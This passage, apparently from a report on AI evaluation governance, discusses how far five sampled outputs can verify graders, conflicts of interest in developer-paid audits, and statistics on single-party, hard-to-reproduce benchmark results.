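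The AI Office is in a somewhat better position, because it receives the developer's full report and can ask for more. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a task looks like, but too few to check the grader's accuracy. If the grader misjudges one output in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples will include a misjudged output.

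Independent assessment is difficult to achieve even before release. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Outsiders who see only a model's outputs tend to detect fewer risks than those with deeper access, but deeper access makes theft or misuse of the model more likely.

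*Evaluation Cards* covers more than 100,000 published results, mostly from general benchmarks, and finds that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Most published results also lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, so many of the disagreements may come from different settings rather than mistakes. Developers could use such disagreements to estimate how much results vary between testers, but two testers who agree may still share an error.
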